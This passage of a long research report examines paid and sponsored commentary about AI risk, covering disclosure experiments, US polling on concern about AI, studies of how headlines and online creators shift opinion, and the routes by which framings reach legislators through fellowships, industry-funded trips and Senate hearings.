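The AI label failed although almost everyone noticed it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label probably gave them no new information. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do cut its effect in half.

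By analogy, "#ad" may do little when a video is obviously an advertisement, while disclosing the sponsor's name and instructions could matter more. But the disclosure in this experiment was unusually damaging because it quoted the chatbot's instruction to conceal its purpose, which might make anyone suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of revealing that instruction from the effect of knowing the chatbot's goal. A creator who openly says "this group paid me" reveals no attempt at concealment. Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, while a TikTok viewer can swipe away.

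### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Among guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses, one group knew about the incentive and another did not.

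Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the suggestion more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left them worse informed, with an average guess of about $18, compared with about $17 among guessers who did not know.

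Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a tie may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel that, once they have warned the listener, the listener is responsible for what follows.

A podcaster with a disclosed AI sponsor could reason in the same way, but the advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect and would not need the guesser's trust again. A podcaster who exaggerates every week risks losing listeners, at least over claims the audience can check. The danger of exaggeration is probably greatest in forecasts about superintelligence or mass unemployment, since listeners who want to discount them have no way of knowing by how much.

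### Which disclosures work best

The evidence favours disclosing commercial ties in a full sentence rather than a tag. In a paid video about AI policy, the presenter might say, "This group paid me for this video and suggested some of the lines." That tells viewers who paid and something about the payer's control over the content. Nobody appears to have tested such a sentence on AI commentary, so this is a judgement based on studies of product links, sponsored articles and chatbots.

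The best place for a disclosure depends on where people are looking. A creator who makes an argument aloud should disclose the payment aloud, ideally before the argument begins. Mathur and colleagues cite television studies in which viewers' understanding improved when disclosures were longer or came before the sponsored material. On-screen text would help people who watch without sound. In an article, a label within the text seems to work better than one above the headline. A newsletter could repeat the disclosure next to the passage about the sponsor.

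Platforms can make disclosure much easier. When creators tag products through YouTube's shopping tool, YouTube automatically adds the words "Earns commission". Sun and colleagues found that clear compliance was about 45 percentage points higher among videos from the shopping section than among similar videos from elsewhere. Creators who join the programme may be more careful anyway, but much of the difference comes from the label. Affiliate companies' published guidance on disclosure was associated with a smaller rise, of about 11 points.

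A platform cannot label a payment for political speech as easily, because there may be no tagged product or tracked sale. It could give creators a box for the sponsor's name and stop removing posts that disclose one. In the United States, TikTok would first have to replace its ban on these payments with a rule that allows them when disclosed.

Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey in which 48% of respondents opposed letting campaigns pay influencers to promote candidates, even if the payments are disclosed, while 18% were in favour and 17% would allow it for some types of content. Many people seem to object to the payments themselves as well as to the secrecy.

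### What disclosure cannot repair

Even when a commercial tie is fully disclosed, viewers cannot tell from the disclosure how much to discount what they hear. They would need to know what the commentator would have said without the money, which is also the hardest thing for researchers to establish. Viewers who know that a sponsor paid for a video may therefore dismiss a sound argument about AI safety or discount a weak one too little.

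Labels also do little about the volume of paid messages. Bensinger and Thompson identified more than 100 creators who received up to $30 a post from a progressive group for videos about the cost of living. One claimed to be a young man struggling to get by near Dallas, but later admitted that he did not live in Texas. One of his videos drew nearly 3 million views. A payment label would not have corrected his lie. Even if every creator had been truthful and labelled every post, the campaign could still have made it seem that everyone was talking about the cost of living.

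More scrutiny can also hurt unpaid commentators. Linzer and colleagues write that commenters now regularly accuse creators of taking money for posts that are unpaid. Most people who do take money don't label their posts, so the lack of a label doesn't show that a scientist who warns about AI is unfunded.

Finally, disclosure applies only to what a commentator publishes, so it would not reveal that a creator dropped a planned video about job losses after signing with a chatbot company.

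## Does commentary change what the public believes about AI risk?

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021, even though the industry now spends far more on promoting its message. In experiments, headlines and online creators have changed opinions slightly. No one appears to have run such an experiment with the paid AI commentary that people see in their feeds.

### The trend in public concern

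The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021 and 50% in 2025. Only 9% were more excited. The table's figures by age group come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

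| Survey | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost the whole rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew used a longer description of AI in 2021, but the change in wording cannot explain the jump, because Pew was already using the present wording in December 2022, when the figure was still 38%. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before that survey. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of what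 people said about it.

Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The margin of error is 1.8 points for all adults and wider for each age group, though chance alone is unlikely to produce changes this large. Expectations about jobs may be part of the reason. Among adults under 30, 73% now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

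Polls in September 2026 asked about the speed of AI development and the risk to human survival instead of general feelings about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

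Both polls followed weeks of alarming news about AI agents, which might have raised the figures. But Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The warnings do not seem to have altered that judgement, although someone could fear a future catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful in daily life.

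### Spending grew while worry stayed high

AI platforms more than doubled their US digital advertising in 2025. *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tripled its communications team over several years to about 80 people, and that AI companies were offering up to $400,000 a year for some communications jobs. Technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, reportedly spent more than $10 million on Super Bowl ad slots in February 2026.

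The share of the population concerned about AI stayed at about half as this spending grew, which suggests that money does not simply buy opinion. Concern rose fastest among adults under 30, the group Microsoft had hired lifestyle influencers to win over.

That is good evidence that the spending didn't simply buy public opinion, but it may still have had some effect. Without the advertising, concern might have reached 60%. Angelo also describes the hiring as a response to public scepticism, so worry may have caused some of the spending.

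Much of the money also goes on selling products. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Meta's promoted a pair of glasses. A commercial can persuade people to switch chatbots without making them less worried about AI.

The industry's message was not consistently reassuring either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A person who heard a company's cheerful commercial and also its warning might reasonably have remembered the warning.

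The timing counts equally against David Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" made the public dislike AI. Most of the increase in concern came before the Future of Life Institute launched its national campaign in 2026 or focused mainly on online creators, and overall concern has barely changed as that spending has grown. Open Philanthropy was already funding at least one animation studio in 2023, so the timing does not rule out some effect from AI-safety money. But a few educational videos are a poor explanation for a 14-point rise in eight months when ChatGPT is an obvious alternative.

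### Attention, belief, worry and policy support

A commentator could change how often people think about AI, what they expect it to do, how much it frightens them, or which laws they want. These do not always change together, and surveys give very different impressions depending on which one they measure.

| What the question measures | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Which problems are most important? | AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (five countries, 2025) |
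| Belief | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years? | 71% said fewer (June 2026) |
| Worry | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned (September 2026) |
| Policy support | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% said yes (September 2026) |

The first row comes from the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The survey's low ranking for AI is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, because people may truthfully say they are concerned when asked about human survival, yet never bring up the subject themselves. Only 38% in the Quinnipiac poll were "very" concerned.

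Support for regulation is also broader than fear of losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Since 86% support safety standards, many supporters must have reasons other than rogue AI. A commentator who convinced these people that extinction was unlikely might not change their view of regulation.

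Public support for caution also has limits. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the main theme of Build American AI's "Team USA" videos. The poll doesn't show whether the videos failed, because nobody knows how many people would have rated competing with China that highly without them.

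### What frightening headlines do

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

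Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between news outlets would not affect the results.

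Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The existential headlines raised ratings of its capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are modest changes after five alarming headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

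Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

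In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public discussion "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

The experiments are strong evidence that thinking about extinction does not automatically push other worries out of a reader's mind. Coverage of extinction could still distract readers by displacing news about other harms. An editor who gives the front page to extinction has less room for an investigation of mortgage algorithms, and readers cannot worry about a harm they never hear of. The experiments could not test this because Hoes and Gilardi chose what everybody read.

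An evening event about AI risk may change beliefs more than a few headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if developers of advanced AI faced no obstacles, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more, which is consistent with learning.

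But these people had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and already put the danger at 50% when they arrived. The survey also had no randomly chosen comparison group, so some may have raised their estimates because everyone around them sounded worried. The result is not good grounds for expecting a 20-point rise if the whole country saw the same talk.

### Which messages people find compelling

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or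 contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This forced choice works well for separating messages that people might all call "important" on an ordinary scale, but it measures only relative appeal. Participants had to pick some messages as the most compelling and others as the least, even if they found all 18 gripping or were left cold by all of them. The win for jobs therefore does not show that anyone's opinion changed, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition.

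Because each theme had three messages, a single clumsy one can also change the theme's average a lot. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

The researchers say openly that they hope to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, including measures against catastrophic risks. They argue that people who will not campaign against extinction might campaign to protect children, and that the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety testing, could reduce both dangers. Two of them also work for the Seismic Foundation, which specialises in communicating about AI safety and so benefits from evidence that the existing messages don't work.

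Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of public concerns is still believable, because Hoes and Gilardi, who were testing a different question, also found more concern about present harms than existential ones. The claim that concern about jobs will lead to laws against catastrophe has much less support. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that lawmaking could stop at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the problem as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

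Internet searches suggest that a specific tragedy can attract more attention than a general warning. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the scientists' statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed low. In August 2025, after news of the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, and those for "AI regulation" also increased. The researchers warn that such data are volatile, and people who search for a news story may forget it within days.

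### What happens when people follow creators

The best evidence on creators' influence comes from an experiment around the 2024 US election. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators who were new to them.

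Some participants received recommendations for progressive political commentators, and others for progressive-minded creators who mostly made videos about food, fashion or entertainment and occasionally discussed policy. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics, and a control group received no recommendations.

Simply recommending a creator had little effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that participants would not learn about it from the quiz itself. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

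By the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who followed non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. On an evenly divided question, a shift of 0.1 moves about four people in every hundred from one side to the other. Part of the gap arose because the group following non-political creators became more conservative, probably by spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well.

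The political commentators had the strongest effects on votes and support for the parties, but neither kind of creator changed how many people registered, voted or joined protests. As with worry about AI, people could change their opinions without acting on them.

Lifestyle creators' occasional political videos seem to have been especially effective. About 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the commentators', yet both groups had similar effects on policy views. Participants also rated the lifestyle creators as more trustworthy and informative. These results may explain why Build American AI wanted family and lifestyle influencers. However, the experiment did not test individual videos, and the two groups differed in other ways besides how often they discussed politics.

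Some of the researchers manage the Better Internet Initiative, which paid the lifestyle creators to make policy videos, so they had an interest in showing that the programme worked. The academic researchers analysed the data without giving the managers access to it, and had published a detailed plan beforehand, which makes it much harder to select only the flattering results.

#### How far this carries over to AI

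A single sponsored video about AI is unlikely to produce the same results as the experiment. Participants watched roughly 55 to 75 videos over several months, and quizzes gave them a reason to pay attention. Someone who scrolls past one "Team USA" clip gets far less exposure.

On the other hand, people probably trust creators they chose themselves more than participants trusted creators whom a research team had picked for them, so Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be a lower bound. Followers can also lose that trust. Chmel and colleagues cite research by Kim and York, which found that loyal followers became less engaged when Instagram influencers suddenly began discussing the Israel–Hamas conflict. A creator who usually posts about children's lunches could similarly lose followers by reading a script about Chinese AI.

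The effect of commentary also depends on its subject. American voters already know where the parties stand on health care and climate change, so a creator's video can remind them which side they are on. There is no such settled party division on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Opinions that aren't tied to party loyalty may be easier to change, but the next video may also reverse the change more easily.

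Other experiments have found less influence. Anand and colleagues detected no change in political attitudes in their experiments with a major news outlet, and Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long field experiment with college students that found no change. Longer exposure and greater trust could explain why Chmel and colleagues got stronger results in their own study, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

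#### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey in which people read the headlines, so their results cannot show whether anybody still felt differently a week later. The message test did not measure whether opinions changed.

Chmel and colleagues surveyed their participants again in January 2025. The differences in policy views and support for the parties were smaller than at the election, but participants who had followed progressive creators were about 10 percentage points more likely to direct a donation to a liberal cause rather than a conservative one. The last quizzes were only weeks earlier, and many participants were still watching the creators, so we don't know how much of this influence would remain a year after they stopped.

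### What one campaign could do to national opinion: an illustration

A rough calculation helps to show what such effects could mean for the whole country. The share of adults who change their answer to a poll question is:

share reached × share of those who watch × effect on each viewer

All the campaign figures below are invented except the larger effect, which comes from the creator experiment. Months of following five creators moved participants by four percentage points, and it is generous to assume that a sponsored campaign moves its viewers as much. The United States has roughly 270 million adults.

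| | Modest campaign | Very large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Adults whose feeds the campaign reaches | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those who watch | 10% | 50% |
| Effect on viewers | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |
| Change in national opinion | 0.01 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Adults who change their answer | 27,000 | About 2.2 million |

Neither campaign's effect would show up in Pew's surveys. Each survey has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 2.5. The trend could therefore look flat even if a campaign had changed the minds of two million people.

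The modest campaign might still be worth buying for a sponsor that cares about a bill worth billions of dollars. At $5,000 a video, the sponsor could hire 66 creators with 412,000 followers each for $330,000. If all those followers were American adults and none followed more than one of the creators, the campaign would reach 27 million people, and each changed answer would cost about $12.

The same formula makes it hard to attribute the 2023 jump in concern to any one campaign. Even if every adult in the country had seen the campaign and moved by four points, that would account for less than a third of the 14-point rise.

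The actual effect could be larger than these figures, because the formula leaves out what happens after people watch the video. Viewers may repeat the argument to friends, or journalists may report on the video and give it a second audience. The effects of several campaigns with the same message could also add up. Opposing campaigns and forgetting would reduce the effect. If half of it faded before the next poll, the very large campaign would have moved national opinion by only 0.4 points.

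## How do framings of AI risk reach legislators?

A campaign too small to show up in a national poll could still matter if it reached legislators. The United States has 535 voting members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators, few of whom specialize in technology. By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

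Staff in that position need somebody to explain the problem, and whoever explains it can choose how to frame it. That person might be a commentator, but legislators also hear from many people who never address the public.

| Route | How a frame arrives | Does it pass through commentary? |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Witnesses speak and answer questions at hearings | Sometimes, because committees invite some well-known commentators |
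| Briefings, email and trips | Companies, researchers and campaigners contact offices directly | Usually no |
| Staff and fellows | Aides explain AI to the legislator and help to write bills | Only through what the aides read and hear |
| Media | Legislators and their aides follow newspapers, newsletters and podcasts | Yes |
| Constituents | Voters write, call, post and answer polls | Indirectly, if commentary influenced the voters |
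| Election spending | Groups pay for advertisements about candidates | Usually no |

Paid commentary competes with more direct kinds of access to legislators. Election spending can even work without changing anyone's beliefs, because a legislator who fears hostile advertisements from a super PAC may vote differently while holding the same views about AI.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislators

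In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two AI policy researchers at Purdue University, tested which kinds of message get a legislator's attention. Working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI. They assigned six versions of the email at random.

Some versions of the message told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The researchers also varied whether the message stressed economics and geopolitics or social and ethical questions. A control group got only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

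The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% relative to the control email, so if 10 of every 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with a story. Expert information raised engagement as much as stories did. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics and geopolitics, regardless of party.

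Random assignment makes this good evidence about attention, but not about votes or even opinions. Someone who clicks on a story about China may disagree with all of it, and in many offices the person who clicked was probably an aide. The control email was also dull, so the 30% partly reflects the effect of having any interesting content.

Stories and expert information did equally well, so a sponsor with one vivid anecdote can apparently get as much attention from legislators as a researcher with a fact sheet. Both kinds of message benefited from a nonpartisan sender, however, and an AI company's email might have done worse.

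Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to engage, which suggests that legislators are receptive to early explanations. Engagement was also much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information may therefore be the hardest to inform.

### Private briefings and paid trips

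Some organisations fly legislators' staff to meet AI companies. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used congressional travel disclosures to identify visits to companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, paid for the trips.

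Another industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, took a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' task force on AI. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that these companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. Disclosure records show who travelled and who paid, but not what the aides heard or whether they believed it.

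People who warn about AI also brief congressional staff privately. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in an email that he had shared a plan for licensing AI developers with about 40 staffers from both parties. Politico obtained the email for its investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Alstott had asked recipients to keep the document off the public internet because, RAND said, it was not final. That April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

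Academics who brief legislators may have commercial ties. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examines a closed-door AI roundtable that Representative Ro Khanna held in February 2024 and finds that people with ties to the technology industry dominated it. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a former Google employee who co-directs a Stanford institute that Google and Microsoft support. A tie like hers is much looser than a lobbyist's salary, so the number of participants with industry ties is weak evidence of how independent the advice was.

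Companies spend far more on lobbying than on any known influencer campaign about AI policy. Meta spent $26 million in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. Although Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, these sums suggest that companies consider direct access to legislators worth paying for.

### Fellows in congressional offices

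Congress also gets advice from fellows, specialists who work in its offices for a year or two while an outside organisation pays them. Federal law has allowed nonprofits to do this since 1970. Fellows can have more influence than visiting lobbyists because they are there when the office decides what to put in a bill.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the most disputed programme. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the animation studios' videos, effectively created Horizon in 2022. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity. Horizon now funds fellows for one or two years at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year.

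By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy, which funds the fellows, has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would shift attention from bias and privacy to licensing rules that protect the leading companies.

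Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. It also argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones.

In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. A preference for applicants who care about catastrophic risks could still affect what fellows work on, even if nobody instructs them.

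#### Industry's own fellows

Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that technology companies were helping to pay for AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. A passage from the article, quoted on the forum belfry.rip, identifies the nonprofit as the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's six AI fellows had substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

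Two of the six fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Both senators therefore had one fellow paid with AI-safety money and another from a programme with industry support. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young called for an analysis of the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people) and the magnitude of its risks. Horizon's critics had predicted this sort of result. But an office that already cares about AI is more likely to ask for a fellow, and Young's office said that its Horizon fellow had little to do with AI policy.

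The origin of the licensing proposal is just as hard to trace. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its Horizon fellow had worked on the plan. The idea could also have come from Sam Altman, who had publicly urged Congress to adopt licensing, or from Alstott, who was circulating his own plan among staff. AI companies disagreed about the idea, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

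The Washington Examiner's later *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* links Horizon to restrictions on chip exports and counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One office belonged to Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls, and others have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

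Researchers could test the programme's influence by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but were not matched. If only the offices with fellows began to talk more about catastrophic risk, selection would be a poor explanation for the change.

#### The missing in-house experts

Supporters and critics of these fellowships agree that Congress depends on them because it lacks experts of its own. It once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a replacement would now cost about $100 million, roughly twice what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025.

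The foundation has a stake in this question because a well-staffed public office would do some of the same work as its AI fellowship for conservatives and the trips it co-sponsors, on which policymakers hear from AI companies. In November 2026, members of both parties introduced another bill to bring the old office back (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*).

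### Six Senate hearings

Hearings are public, so researchers can compare what witnesses and senators said. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry. The paper's appendix does not support this. It lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight (38%) have only an industry label. Including the three labeled as both industry and research would raise the share to 52%, and adding two people who had left the industry would raise it to 62%.

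The industry witnesses also had differing interests. They included the heads of Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes, and OpenAI, whose products can generate them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, appeared at a hearing for insiders, not as a representative of the company.

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. Senators sometimes repeated the first idea without the witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems "aren't yet capable" of this. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

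Leach gives examples of senators dropping caveats, which resembles the way attribution disappears between a press release and a headline, but doesn't count how often senators kept or dropped them. One example is weak because Senator Dick Durbin did hedge, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

Some of the quotations are not evidence that senators got their ideas from the witnesses quoted alongside them, because the senators spoke first. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first. Booker may have picked it up from other people in the industry.

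Leach also argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on laws that would meaningfully shape AI. Blumenthal did say he didn't expect a pause in development, but his licensing plan shows that he still wanted to control who could develop advanced systems.

Writing as a critic of the industry, Leach describes AI models as machines that copy and predict but do not learn, and treats the promised benefits as unproven. AI has since advanced well beyond that description and now contributes to scientific discoveries that were speculative in 2023. This progress makes Altman's forecast look better, but it does not justify dropping his caveat at the time.

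Witnesses who warn of catastrophe can also make an impression on legislators. After Alstott and others testified about AI risks in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their words "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests he was already worried.

### Do legislators follow the public and the press?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs that public discussion of AI comes before discussion in Congress. The study covers 2017 to 2019 and uses 4.9 million public Twitter posts tagged #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles.

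When public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large weekly swing, members of Congress posted 22% more about AI than usual in the same week. A one-standard-deviation rise in New York Times coverage went with a 13% increase. In a second analysis, which covered the following weeks, public attention also predicted attention in Congress, but not the reverse.

The pattern held for AI in general and for its economic benefits, but public posts had no statistically significant effect on how often Congress discussed AI ethics or international competition. If legislators listen to the public mainly about innovation, people who post about biased algorithms may have less influence than the overall result suggests.

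The effect is also small in absolute terms, since a 22% increase was only about 1.5 extra posts a week from the whole of Congress. People who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. Many probably work in the industry, so some of what the study counts as public opinion may be marketing. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because an outside event could have prompted everyone to post.

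Legislators' letters sometimes give more direct evidence, because they cite sources. In June 2026, three House Republicans asked the government to brief them on foreign campaigns to slow American AI. They relied on investigations by two advocacy groups, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, according to The Washington Times (2026). A July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) asked the Justice Department to look into foreign funding of AI advocacy, and its footnotes cite a Fox News article and testimony to Congress. A citation shows that the office used a source, but not that the source changed anyone's mind, because an aide can look for references after the legislator has decided what to say.

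Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of how a framing reached legislators. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). People who work on AI safety often use "warning shot" for a smaller failure that reveals a larger danger. The phrase has reached Congress, but it could have come from a podcast, a fellow, a witness or a campaigner.

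### What party politics explains

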